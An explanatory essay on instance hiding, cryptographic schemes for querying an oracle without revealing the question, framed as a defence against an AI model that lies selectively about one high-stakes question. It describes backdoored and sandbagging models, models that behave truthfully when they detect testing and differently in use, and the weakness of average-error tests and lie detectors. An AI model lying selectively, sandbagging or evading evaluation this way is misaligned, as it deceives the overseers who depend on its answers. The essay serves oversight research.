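# Instance hiding and whether a queried AI can tell which question matters

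## What problem would hiding the question solve?

Instance hiding is a cryptographic technique for getting help with a computation without revealing its input. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1987) describes it with two players. A wants to know f(x) for some x but lacks the power to compute it. B can compute f, and will send back f(y) for any y that A supplies. A must turn x into a y from which B cannot infer x, then recover f(x) from f(y). The danger in that setting is that B learns something about x. If B is an AI model, it may also recognise the question and answer it falsely.

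Suppose a company asks an AI model 10,000 questions over a year, and the model answers 9,999 of them truthfully. The remaining question is whether a supplier's software is safe to connect to the payment system. The model has worked out that the software contains a backdoor, but it answers yes, and nobody at the company has the skill to check. The model's record is 99.99% correct. A model that never lied but made 100 mistakes would score 99%, so anyone choosing between the two by score would choose the model that lied.

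The company is the querier, the weaker party that sends the queries, and the model is the oracle, the stronger party that answers them. The question about the supplier's software is the target question, written x, whose true answer the querier wants. A policy is the rule that determines a model's answer to each input. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI weather reporter, whose policy specifies an answer for every pairing of a weather report with a question about the weather. A selective liar is a policy that answers almost all questions truthfully but answers a chosen set falsely.

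A model's error set is the set of queries it answers wrongly, whether by accident or design. The average error, ε, is the share of queries, drawn from a stated distribution, that fall in the error set. In the company's case, ε is 0.0001 if each of the 10,000 questions is equally likely to come up. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a common definition on which a model lies only when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. Belief mostly doesn't matter for the mathematics of hiding, which depends on which queries are in the error set.

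### Why a good average says little about one question

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the selective liar an exact form. Let f be the original function and D the distribution of inputs. An attacker replaces f with a function f* that satisfies two conditions:

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

where x* is one particular input, the trigger. The conditions are perfectly compatible. If x* comes up once in 10,000 draws, f* can be wrong there and nowhere else with ε at 0.0001, and if x* is rarer still, ε can be smaller still.

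A tester who draws n questions independently from D and looks at the answers misses the whole error set with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.0001, a test of 1,000 questions misses it about 90% of the time, and the tester needs roughly 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of drawing even one question from that set. The tester must also know the right answer to recognize the lie, and often nobody knows the answers to the questions most worth putting to a stronger party.

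The mismatch between tests and use is large in practice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so tests can miss rare failures even when both sets of queries come from the same distribution. As a partial remedy, they estimate the probability that the model produces the bad behaviour on each test query, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to much larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts of the worst query's risk fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But the method needs risk to rise in a regular way towards the tail, and a policy that is reliably truthful on everything except one question provides no such trend to extrapolate from.

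Training has much the same weakness, because it adjusts a model according to its reward on sampled questions. If the questions count equally, one lie in 10,000 loses the model only one ten-thousandth of the available reward, and ordinary mistakes will usually have a much larger effect. Friedl and colleagues prove that even if all the feedback during training is correct, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The alignment team at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, states the point about error rates most directly in its 2025 research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the fraction ε of failures as scattered at random according to the data distribution, but the worst case for safety is a model that "could strategically control the failures".

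Researchers can build rough versions of such a policy. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours. One underperforms on maths questions in English but performs normally in other languages. Another gives uncritical praise when the user appears to be a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and balanced feedback to everyone else. These behaviours affect far more than one question, and the researchers trained them in deliberately. The models therefore show that a model can be dishonest in a narrow set of cases and otherwise behave normally, but not that such dishonesty arises without deliberate training.

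The same experiment suggests that catching the lies is hard. Detectors that used the models' internal activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning showed their hidden beliefs. In theoretical work, Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can reliably recognise the trigger when the model may be any circuit of polynomial size (roughly, any program of manageable size), even given the model's full description. A defence that doesn't require detecting the lies would therefore be valuable.

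### Taking away the liar's aim

To lie only about a target question, a model has to recognise that question. It can't do so if each query looks the same whatever the target is. An instance-hiding scheme is a way of querying an oracle, here the model, so that what the oracle sees does not depend on the target question, except for its length.

*InstaHide* (2020), a paper on private machine learning, restates the simplest classical example. To compute f(x), where f is a linear function on the integers modulo a prime, the querier picks a random number r, sends x + r to one oracle and r to another, and subtracts the second reply from the first, since f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Each query's marginal distribution, meaning its distribution when considered without the other query, is uniform over the whole range. But anyone who sees both queries can subtract them to recover x, so the scheme works only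 if the two oracles don't share their queries.

An oracle that receives x + r can spoil the answer about x only by answering that query falsely, and the query reveals nothing about x. If it gives false answers on only a few numbers, it will nearly always miss the query, but if it does so on a large share of them, its average error will be high enough for a modest random test to detect. The oracle can therefore no longer target x with a narrow set of false answers. How widely it must answer falsely instead depends on the number of queries and how much they leak.

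Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply this reasoning to a model bought from an untrusted supplier. They imagine a tax authority that screens filings with a model that is 90% accurate on the population but clears everyone on a secret whitelist. Asking about slight variations on a suspicious filing and taking the most common answer does not get round the whitelist, because whoever planted it can also corrupt the model's answers on those variations without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Their method instead queries the model at correlated random points, each drawn from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so that no single query looks unusual. Their proofs for this kind of querying cover cases where the true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, which are very different from a question in English about a supplier's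 software.

### What exactly would the model have to not know?

"Hiding the question" is ambiguous, which causes trouble once the queries are in ordinary language. Three inferences could help a model decide when to lie.

A model might infer what the question is. This is the inference that cryptographic schemes block, though only in part. In the setting of Abadi and colleagues, A hides the instance from B, but B still knows which function f it is computing. An oracle for tax fraud, for example, would still know that it was dealing with tax fraud.

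A model might also infer the larger question behind a query. The company could leave out the supplier and the payment system and ask only whether a certain function checks the length of its input. The model can read that whole query, but to target a lie it must also infer that the answer feeds into a security verdict. A variable name or the previous query may reveal this.

A scheme might also need to hide whether anyone will check the answer or act on it. A model that can tell a test from real use can be truthful in every test without hindering its plans, whatever the questions are. It can do this even when the content is fully visible, since the useful evidence lies in things like formatting, timing or who seems to be asking. Christiano and colleagues describe this case when they compare the backdoor to a model that cooperates while subtle cues suggest it is in training and stops when the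 cues are missing. A scheme could conceal x perfectly and still fail to hide this if the test queries all arrived before a known date and the real ones after it. The average error measured in the tests would then be no guide to the average error in use.

### Where correctness comes from

Hiding a question doesn't ensure a correct answer. If a model answers every query wrongly, an instance-hiding scheme will recover a wrong or meaningless answer. Correctness has to come from either low average error on the distribution of hidden queries or a proof that the querier can check. With such a proof, the querier doesn't need hiding to guard against wrong answers. For example, a querier who asks for the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying, whether or not the model could tell that the question mattered.

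Low average error is the more interesting route, and an example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows what it can and can't do by itself. A program P is meant to add and subtract modulo n but returns wrong values on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the querier picks a random u, asks P for x + u and y − u, and then asks P to add the two results, so that u cancels. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer reduces the error very quickly, and the querier doesn't need to know which inputs P gets wrong.

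This method depends on the errors being scattered, because the query for x + u reveals x. Suppose P were off by one on every sum whose first number is x. It would err on at most one input in n, which no realistic test would detect when n is large. But almost every repetition would return the same wrong total, and the majority vote would select it. To guard against deliberately placed errors, the querier has to mask x as well.

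Some failures escape both protections. Friedl and colleagues worry about a model that learns to give the answers human evaluators would judge true, which match honest answers wherever the evaluators are right. Such a model isn't targeting any particular question, so hiding which one matters doesn't help. Its average error will also look acceptable if the people who mark the test share its mistake. An honest model can also be wrong. The Alignment Project, a research fund, says in its 2025 list of open problems that honesty is intuitively necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

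### Guarantees that hold for most questions

This problem is part of research on scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes scalable oversight as the question of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the problem. One is to find a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and the other is to find a mechanism that catches false or harmful outputs at the time of use. Hiding the question is closer to the second, though it makes it hard for the model to direct a false answer at the question that matters rather than catching the answer afterward.

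Guarantees in this field often take the form "correct on most questions". For example, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the model to answer almost all questions from a given distribution correctly. That is enough for many purposes. *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes when we care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires ρk to be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before the model can learn from the results. A model that drafts replies to customers probably meets that condition, but one that makes decisions about the payment system does not.

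*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how important the condition is. It outlines an argument that an AI research agent in a sealed datacentre is safe. Training is supposed to limit the agent's mistakes to a fraction ε of cases. Nobody can say where the remaining mistakes will fall, so Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that each one does the worst damage available. The argument then requires that Z, the number of bad actions needed to cause an unacceptable outcome, be larger than the number the agent can take in one run. For the company with the payment system, Z is one, so the argument fails, as they accept it would in any high-stakes setting. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs in such settings, so that no single response is used on its own. Averaging helps when errors are scattered, but a model that recognises the target question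 can give the same false answer every time.

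## How can someone get an answer without revealing the question?

To stop a model recognising the target question, the querier has to get the answer without sending the question itself. Fortnow and Szegedy, in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*, illustrate the problem with a man named Frank, who is allowed to use a database but can't reveal his question to it for security reasons. Beaver (1990), in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, recounts that Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian wondered whether a weak private device, such as a smart card, could use a powerful shared computer and still keep its user's data private.

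*On Hiding Information from an Oracle* appeared as an extended abstract in 1987 and in full in 1989. In its scheme, a querier who wants f(x) uses a secret random number to disguise x as another instance of the same problem, y, then uses the number again to recover f(x) from the oracle's answer, f(y). The paper calls f encryptable if the querier can do its part with its limited resources and the oracle can't infer x from y. The hard part is choosing a y that is related closely enough to x for f(y) to be useful but looks unrelated to anyone without the secret number.

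### Hiding a discrete logarithm

The discrete logarithm is the standard example. Multiplication modulo the prime p = 23 keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The number g = 5 is a generator, meaning that its powers 5⁰, 5¹, ..., 5²¹ include each number from 1 to 22 exactly once. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it. Computing a power is easy even when the prime has hundreds of digits, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the exponent from the power.

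Suppose the querier wants the discrete logarithm of 8.

1. It draws r at random from 0 to 21 and gets 9.
2. It computes 5⁹ = 11 and multiplies: 8 × 11 = 88, which is 19 modulo 23. It sends 19.
3. The oracle replies 15, because 5¹⁵ = 19.
4. The querier subtracts 9 and gets 6. Indeed, 5⁶ = 8.

Multiplying by 5⁹ adds 9 to the logarithm, so subtracting 9 from the reply gives the original logarithm. Exponents wrap round at 22, because 5²² = 1. If the querier had drawn r = 20, it would have sent 4 and received 4. It would then have calculated 4 − 20 = −16 and added 22 to get 6 again.

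The number 19 tells the oracle nothing about the target. If the target is 8, the querier sends 19 only when r = 9. If the target is 10, it sends 19 only when r = 12, and if the target is 3, only when r = 21. Whatever the target, exactly one of the 22 equally likely values of r leads to 19, and the same goes for every other possible query. In symbols, for any target x and any query y,

P(query = y | target = x) = 1/(p − 1).

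More computing power doesn't help the oracle, because the query contains no information about the target. If the oracle falsifies only its reply to 19, it spoils the answer about 8 one time in 22, and the answer about any other target just as often.

The querier needs a new r for each question. Suppose it asks about 8 and then about 10, with r = 9 both times. It sends 19 and then 18. An oracle that suspects the reuse can divide 18 by 19 modulo 23 and get 7, which is also 10 divided by 8. The oracle doesn't know either target, but it knows their ratio, so if it learns one it can compute the other.

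### What the oracle learns and what it doesn't

*Complexity-theoretic limitations on blind delegated quantum computation* (Aaronson, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2017) restates the full definition that Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian gave. A scheme for a yes-or-no function f has three algorithms that the querier can run in polynomial time (roughly, in a manageable number of steps). The first draws a secret key before the conversation starts. The second computes each message from x, the key and the oracle's replies so far. The third computes an answer from x, the key and all the replies, and this answer must equal f(x) with probability at least 1/2 + 1/poly(|x|), where |x| is the length of x. That is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the querier can repeat the scheme with new keys and take the majority answer. Beaver's version allows no wrong answers. In the discrete-logarithm scheme, which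 has a single round, the key is 9, the message is 8 × 5⁹, and the last step subtracts 9.

For the hiding, treat the target as a random variable X and the whole exchange of messages as another, T. The scheme leaks at most L(X) if X and T are independent given L(X). In other words, for every target x and transcript t,

P(X = x | T = t, L(X)) = P(X = x | L(X)).

In the best case, L(X) is just the length of the target. Beaver adds a complementary definition, in which a scheme hides at least H(X), some feature of the target, if H(X) is independent of the messages. Both conditions must hold for every distribution of X, and Beaver assumes the oracle knows this distribution.

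The definition guarantees only that the queries themselves tell the oracle nothing new about the target. If an AI model has already read the emails in which the company decides to ask about 8, it still knows the target when 19 arrives, and it can answer 19 falsely with complete confidence.

The oracle needs g and p to compute a discrete logarithm, so the scheme above leaks both, along with the length of the input. A querier who always uses the same unusual prime could often be recognized by it. Beaver fixes this by letting the length determine both numbers. For inputs of length n, p is the smallest prime above 2ⁿ and g is its smallest generator. The querier sends n, the oracle sends back p and g, and the rest of the scheme is unchanged, so only the length leaks.

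But this works only if the oracle sends the right numbers. Suppose that in the small example it sent 2 in place of 5. The powers of 2 modulo 23 reach only 11 of the 22 numbers, including the target 8. Multiplying by 2ʳ would keep 8 inside that half and keep a target such as 10 outside it, so the oracle would learn from the query which half contained the target. The querier can catch this if it knows the prime factors of p − 1, because it can then test whether a number is a generator. Still, a scheme that hides x perfectly from an honest oracle can fail against a dishonest one, which is the case that matters here.

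The problem also depends on limiting the querier's time. Beaver points out that a querier with very little memory but unlimited time could hide any target. The oracle would send every instance of the right length with its answer, and the querier would wait for its own. This would be practical for a list of 22 numbers, but not for all 100-digit numbers.

The definition sets no limit on the oracle's computing time, which distinguishes hiding from ordinary encryption. In *Secure Circuit Evaluation*, Abadi and Feigenbaum (1990) say that a player hides a secret if its messages are independent of the secret, and encrypts the secret if the messages depend on it but nobody can detect or exploit this in polynomial time. (By this standard, the querier can hide the inputs of the functions that the 1987 paper calls "encryptable".) Hiding is reassuring when the oracle is assumed to be the stronger party,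 because the querier doesn't have to guess what the oracle can't compute.

### Why some problems need only one oracle

The discrete logarithm has a random self-reduction, which is a way to compute the answer to any instance from the answers to randomly distributed instances of the same problem. If a single random instance is enough, and its distribution is the same for every target of a given length, then sending that instance to a single oracle gives the querier an instance-hiding scheme.

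This works for discrete logarithms because the querier can make a random instance whose answer it already knows. It picks the exponent 9 and then computes 5⁹, which is easier than finding the exponent from the result. It mixes this solved instance into the target and removes the known answer from the reply. *InstaHide* describes the one-oracle version of its linear example in the same way. A querier that already knows f(r) doesn't need a second oracle to supply it, but it must not reuse r.

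Mu and Vasudevan, in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, give an example where the querier has to do this twice. The unknown exponent sits inside another exponent. In a small version, the target is 9 and the querier wants the e for which

2^(2^e mod 11) = 9 modulo 23.

The querier starts with the outer exponent. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so it draws a number from 0 to 10 and gets 8. Since 2⁸ = 3 modulo 23, it sends 9 × 3 = 27, which is 4. The oracle replies 2, because 2² = 4, and the querier computes 2 − 8 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The outer exponent is therefore 5, and the querier now needs the e for which 2^e = 5 modulo 11. These powers repeat every 10 steps, so it draws a new number from 0 to 9 and gets 9. Since 2⁹ = 6 modulo 11, it sends 5 × 6 = 30, which is 8. The oracle replies 3, and 3 − 9 = −6, which is 4 modulo 10, so e = 4.

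The second query depends on the first reply. If the querier had sent the 5 undisguised, the oracle could have computed 2⁵ = 9 (mod 23) and recovered the target. The second random number prevents this by disguising the 5. The oracle receives 4 and then 8, a pair that is equally likely for every possible target. Mu and Vasudevan don't know whether a single round would be enough.

Other random self-reductions need several random instances, and then one oracle may not be enough. One example is the permanent of a matrix, which is related to the determinant but much harder to compute. To find the permanent of an n × n matrix M, the querier picks a random matrix R, asks for the permanents of M + R, M + 2R and so on up to M + (n + 1)R, and fits a polynomial through the replies. Each matrix looks random by itself, but an oracle that sees the first two can recover M by doubling the first and subtracting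 the second. The querier would therefore have to send the matrices to separate oracles that don't communicate.

Few hard problems have this kind of structure. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists the permanent, the discrete logarithm, quadratic residuosity and certain lattice problems among those with known worst-case to average-case reductions. Such a reduction means that a method for solving most random instances of a related problem can be used to solve any instance of the original. The listed problems come mostly from algebra and number theory. The paper also notes that general reductions of this type are unlikely to exist for NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and logic problems.

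### When the answer is only yes or no

A random instance can hide the question but still reveal the answer. This is a particular danger with yes-or-no problems, where a reduction naturally turns an instance whose answer is yes into another whose answer is also yes.

Beaver distinguishes two conditions on a reduction. The weaker one requires the reduction to turn every yes-instance into a uniformly random yes-instance of the same length, but lets it turn a no-instance into any no-instance. It could even leave the no-instance unchanged, and the oracle would then receive the target itself. The two-sided condition also requires every no-instance to become a uniformly random no-instance. Beaver shows that any problem meeting the two-sided condition has a one-oracle scheme that leaks at most the target's length and answer.

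For some problems the querier can hide the answer as well. Abadi and Feigenbaum describe how to do it for quadratic residuosity, which asks whether a number u is a square modulo k. Here k is the product of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and u comes from a set in which half the numbers are squares and half are not, but nobody knows an efficient way to tell which is which without the two primes. The querier picks a random b with no factor in common with k, flips a coin to set c to 0 or 1, and sends

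v = u · b² · (−1)^c modulo k.

Multiplying by b² never changes whether a number is a square, while multiplying by −1 always does for this type of k. So the querier keeps the oracle's answer if c = 0 and reverses it if c = 1.

If k = 77 (7 × 11), u = 6, b = 3 and c = 1, then v = −54, which is 23 modulo 77. The oracle correctly replies that 23 is a square, since 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. The querier reverses this and concludes that 6 is not a square. The set for k = 77 contains 30 numbers, and v is equally likely to be any of them, whatever u is. Without the coin, v would be one of the 15 squares if u were a square and one of the 15 others if it were not. This would satisfy the two-sided condition, but the oracle would learn the answer. Even with the coin, the oracle sees k.

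Hiding the answer helps the querier detect a lying oracle. Suppose the oracle answers "square" every time. Without the coin, the querier always concludes that its target is a square, and repeating the question only makes it more confident. With the coin, its conclusion depends on c, so two runs on the same target disagree half the time, whereas an honest oracle would lead it to the same conclusion in every run. If the querier could disguise security questions this way, a model trying to make every one come out as "safe" couldn't tell which reply the querier would read as "safe".

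### When the oracle must also prove its answer

Fortnow and Szegedy describe the oracle in the original setting as trustworthy. In *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup (1991) point out that the querier in an instance-hiding scheme doesn't have to trust anyone with its input, but does have to trust the oracle to behave correctly. They introduce the instance-hiding proof system, in which the querier acts as a verifier and the oracle as a prover, so the querier also gets convincing evidence that the answer is right.

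In the discrete-logarithm scheme, the querier can check the oracle's answer without further evidence. When the oracle replies 15, the querier computes 5¹⁵ and sees that it is 19. Mu and Vasudevan turn this into a yes-or-no problem by asking whether the target's logarithm has some easily tested property, such as being divisible by 3. The prover supplies only the logarithms of random numbers, and the querier tests for the property, so the prover needn't be told what the property is.

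Their general definition covers problems where every valid instance is either a yes-instance or a no-instance. The querier holds x, and the prover receives only its length n. The definition has three requirements:

- Completeness: if x is a yes-instance and the prover follows the protocol, the querier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: if x is a no-instance, no strategy by the prover makes the querier accept with probability greater than δ.
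- Hiding: for every strategy the prover might use, there is a simulator that receives n but not x, and whose output is within statistical distance η of everything the prover sees, for every x of length n.

Statistical distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The simulator is an imaginary program that forges the prover's side of the conversation. If it can do this convincingly without x, the prover can't have learned much about x from the real conversation.

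The simulator can easily forge a conversation about discrete logarithms. It picks 15 at random, computes 5¹⁵ = 19, and writes down "query 19, reply 15". The real conversation about 8 looked exactly like this, but the simulator never received the 8 or solved a discrete logarithm. If the prover is dishonest, the simulator picks a random number from 1 to 22, runs the prover's strategy on it, and writes down the result. The forgery matches the real conversation perfectly in both cases, so η = 0.

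The requirement limits how selectively the prover can lie. Whether the prover decides to answer falsely depends only on what it sees, so the probability that it does can differ by at most η between the simulation and a real conversation, and by at most 2η between conversations about any two targets of the same length. The prover can still lie, but it must lie almost equally often about all targets of the same length.

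When the querier can't check a scheme's answers, it can sometimes get a proof of them without revealing the question. Beaver and colleagues report Feigenbaum and Ostrovsky's result that a function has an instance-hiding proof with one prover exactly when it has a one-oracle scheme and a computer can evaluate it with a polynomial amount of memory. In the construction that Mu and Vasudevan use, the querier runs the ordinary scheme, then asks for a proof that, for every possible target of this length, nearly all of the secret random choices consistent with the finished transcript would lead to the right answer. Because the statement covers every target, asking for its proof doesn't single one out. Known interactive proofs work for any statement that a computer can settle with polynomial memory, including this one. When there are several rounds, the prover must also show along the way that its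 replies haven't made the querier's next message depend on the target.

The querier's reaction to a reply can also leak information. In the double-exponent protocol, a querier that catches a false first reply still sends its second query and rejects only at the end. Mu and Vasudevan include this delay to preserve the hiding. Stopping early would in effect send the prover another message, which it can learn from.

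A failed proof doesn't mean that the answer is no, since a prover can always make a proof fail by sending nonsense. But Mu and Vasudevan prove that whenever a problem has an instance-hiding proof, so does the same problem with yes and no swapped. The querier can therefore ask for a proof of yes and a proof of no. An uncooperative prover can leave the querier without an answer, but has very little chance of giving it a wrong one. The company with the payment system would be much better off with no answer than with a wrong one stated confidently.

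### How this differs from a zero-knowledge proof

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are much better known, protect the prover instead of the verifier. Both sides know x, and the prover wants to prove something about it to the verifier without giving away a secret. In Mu and Vasudevan's example, the prover holds a secret key and proves a fact about a message encrypted with it. The simulator for a zero-knowledge proof receives x and forges what the verifier sees, which shows that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. In an instance-hiding proof, the simulator receives only n and forges what the prover sees.

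Quadratic residuosity shows that a method can hide the querier's question without protecting the prover's knowledge. The prover could back up its claim that v is a square by sending a square root of v. If v isn't a square, then −v is, and the prover could send a square root of that. The querier can check either root by squaring it, and the query still reveals nothing about u. But the prover gives away far more than a yes or no. Suppose the querier picks 3 and sends its square, 9, and the prover returns 52, which is also a square root of 9 modulo 77. The querier subtracts 3 from 52 to get 49, and the largest factor that 49 shares with 77 is 7. The querier has now factored k, so it can answer every later question about squares modulo 77 by itself.

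An instance-hiding proof can protect the prover as well as the querier. According to Beaver and colleagues, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then every instance-hiding proof with one prover has a version that is also zero-knowledge against a querier with limited computing power. The prover's protection is limited because it doesn't know x, so it can't stop the querier from switching to another input of the same length. It can only ensure that the querier learns the value of f at one input and nothing more.

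Instance-hiding proofs are easier to run in parallel than zero-knowledge proofs, which don't in general stay zero-knowledge when run that way. Running k instance-hiding proofs at the same time multiplies the hiding error η by at most k, so 100 runs with an error of one in a million each have a combined error of at most one in ten thousand. Mu and Vasudevan remark that research on instance-hiding proofs nevertheless became very sparse soon after their invention, while zero-knowledge proofs found many practical uses. Much of the theory assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no AI model has. Mu and Vasudevan leave open what instance-hiding proofs could do with provers that run in a reasonable time.

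## What do several separated oracles make possible?

Hiding a target from one oracle requires special structure that most problems lack. In 1986 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest raised the question of using several oracles that can't communicate with one another. Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum showed in 1990 that n + 1 separated oracles are enough to hide an n-bit target for any boolean function, a rule that assigns a yes or no to each string of bits. Each oracle learns only the target's length, n.

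### Querying along a random line

The boolean function AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. Suppose the target is (1, 1) and the querier can't work out the answer itself.

The AND of two bits x₁ and x₂ equals their product, x₁x₂. Multiplication also works on other numbers, so the querier can ask about points that aren't pairs of bits. All the arithmetic here is modulo 7, which makes the numbers 0 to 6 a finite field, meaning a finite set where you can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except 0.

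The querier picks a random direction, say (3, 5), with each coordinate drawn from 0 to 6. It then takes one, two and three steps from the target in that direction and sends each of the three resulting points to a different oracle.

| Oracle | Point on the line | Query (mod 7) | Reply (mod 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 3, 1 + 5) | (4, 6) | 24 = 3 |
| 2 | (1 + 6, 1 + 10) | (0, 4) | 0 |
| 3 | (1 + 9, 1 + 15) | (3, 2) | 6 |

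After t steps the product is (1 + 3t)(1 + 5t), which is a quadratic in t. Three values determine a quadratic, so the querier can work back to t = 0, where the target lies. For any quadratic q,

q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3).

Here that gives 3·3 − 3·0 + 6 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7. So the querier learns that AND(1, 1) = 1 without sending (1, 1) to any oracle.

Oracle 1 can't tell which target led to the query (4, 6). The direction (3, 5) leads there from (1, 1), but so does (3, 6) from (1, 0), (4, 5) from (0, 1) and (4, 6) from (0, 0). The querier was equally likely to pick any of the 49 directions, so this query has probability 1/49 whatever the target. The same is true for the other two oracles, because exactly one direction leads from a given target to a given point in two steps, and exactly one does in three. Each query, taken alone, is therefore uniformly distributed.

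Two oracles that compare queries can find the target immediately. Doubling (4, 6) and subtracting (0, 4) gives (8, 8), which is (1, 1) modulo 7. Even if the oracles didn't know how many steps each query was from the target, they could still find it, because the two queries determine the line and (1, 1) is the only pair of bits on that line.

### From AND to any boolean function

The same method works for any boolean function f once the oracles have a polynomial that agrees with f on all n-bit strings. One such polynomial is a sum of products, with one product for each n-bit string a where f(a) = 1. Each product has n factors: xᵢ if the i-th bit of a is 1, and 1 − xᵢ if it is 0. The product for a equals 1 at a and 0 at every other n-bit string, so the sum equals f on all of these strings. For OR, which returns 1 if either of two bits is 1, the sum simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

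This polynomial has degree at most n, so along a line it becomes a polynomial in t whose degree is also at most n. Its values at n + 1 points determine it. The querier therefore needs n + 1 oracles and a field with at least n + 2 elements, since no oracle can receive the point at t = 0.

The drawback is that the oracles must answer at points that aren't ordinary inputs. An oracle for OR might have to evaluate it at (4, 6), where the polynomial gives 10 − 24 = −14, which is 0 modulo 7. Logic doesn't define "4 or 6", so the answer comes entirely from the polynomial. In general, the polynomial's value at such a point can depend on f at all 2ⁿ ordinary inputs. This isn't an obstacle in theory, where the oracles have unlimited computing power.

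It is a serious obstacle for the company that wants to know whether its supplier's software is safe. A question of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, is 800 bits long. The company could afford 801 calls to an AI model, but in each call the model would have to compute a sum over as many as 2⁸⁰⁰ possible texts, nearly all of them gibberish, and being able to answer the English question wouldn't help it do that. The method suits a function like the permanent much better, because the permanent is already a polynomial in the entries of a matrix, so every query is another matrix.

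### How many oracles are needed?

Beaver describes a way to save one oracle. The querier runs the scheme twice, with the first bit of the target set to 0 in one run and 1 in the other, and keeps the result from the run where that bit is correct. Each run has one fewer unknown bit, so it needs only n oracles. Fixing more bits saves more oracles, but each extra bit doubles the number of runs, so a querier with limited time can save only about c log n oracles, for a constant c.

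Beaver, Feigenbaum, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway reduced the number of oracles further, to n/(c log n) for any constant c. They group the bits into blocks and treat each product of bits within a block as a new variable. For example, a 16-bit target makes four blocks of four bits. Each block has 15 such products, and every term of the polynomial needs at most one product from each block, so the degree falls from 16 to 4. Five oracles are then enough, instead of the 17 that the basic scheme needs, but each query contains 60 numbers instead of 16.

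Nobody has established the smallest number of oracles that works for every function. Fortnow and Szegedy found evidence that two oracles aren't enough for the hardest problems in NP if each replies with a single bit. *Bounded Simultaneous Messages* (Bogdanov, Dinesh and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader limit for two oracles and a single round of queries. If the replies are at most n/30 bits long, then for most functions the querier needs a circuit with more than 2^(n/4) components, which is far too large for a querier that is supposed to be weaker than the oracles.

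### Conspiring before the queries and during them

The number of oracles needed also depends on what they may share. In *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), n oracles are enough for any boolean function if they can plan together beforehand but can't communicate once the protocol starts. If they can't share anything even beforehand, two are enough.

The line scheme allows the oracles to plan together in advance. They all evaluate the same polynomial, so each can know exactly how the others would answer every possible query. This doesn't reveal the target, because the querier picks the line's direction later and keeps it secret.

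In the scheme with two oracles, each oracle holds secrets that the other must not learn. Someone takes a table of all the answers, masks each one with a random bit, and shuffles the table using a random string v. One oracle gets the masking bits and the other gets the masked answers, both in shuffled order. Each also gets a share of v that reveals nothing about v on its own. The querier combines the shares to recover v, then adds v to its target bit by bit, without carrying, to find the position of the target's entry. It asks both oracles for the bit at that position and adds the two bits in the same way to get the answer. For example, if v is 10 and the target is 11, the position is 01. If the oracles hold 1 and 0 there, the answer is 1 + 0 = 1.

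This does not contradict either of the limits on two oracles, because those apply when a query has to look random even to someone who knows what both oracles hold. It is of little practical use for questioning an AI, because whoever prepares the tables must already have every answer, and each pair of tables can be used for only one question.

The querier can also protect its target if some of the oracles communicate during the protocol. If it replaces the random line with a random curve of degree d, any d oracles can pool their queries and still learn nothing. Beaver calls the general method a (k, m)-locally random reduction. It produces m queries, and the joint distribution of any k of them is the same for all targets of a given length. The AND scheme is a (1, 3) reduction. Beaver also describes a (10, 21) reduction for multiplying two numbers, in which any ten of the 21 oracles could pool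 their queries without learning either number.

### Looking something up in private

Private information retrieval is a practical technique that grew out of these schemes. In *Private Information Retrieval*, Chor, Goldreich and colleagues (1998) give the example of an investor who wants to look up a stock price without revealing which stock. Several servers hold copies of the same database, and the investor sends each server a query whose distribution doesn't depend on which stock they want.

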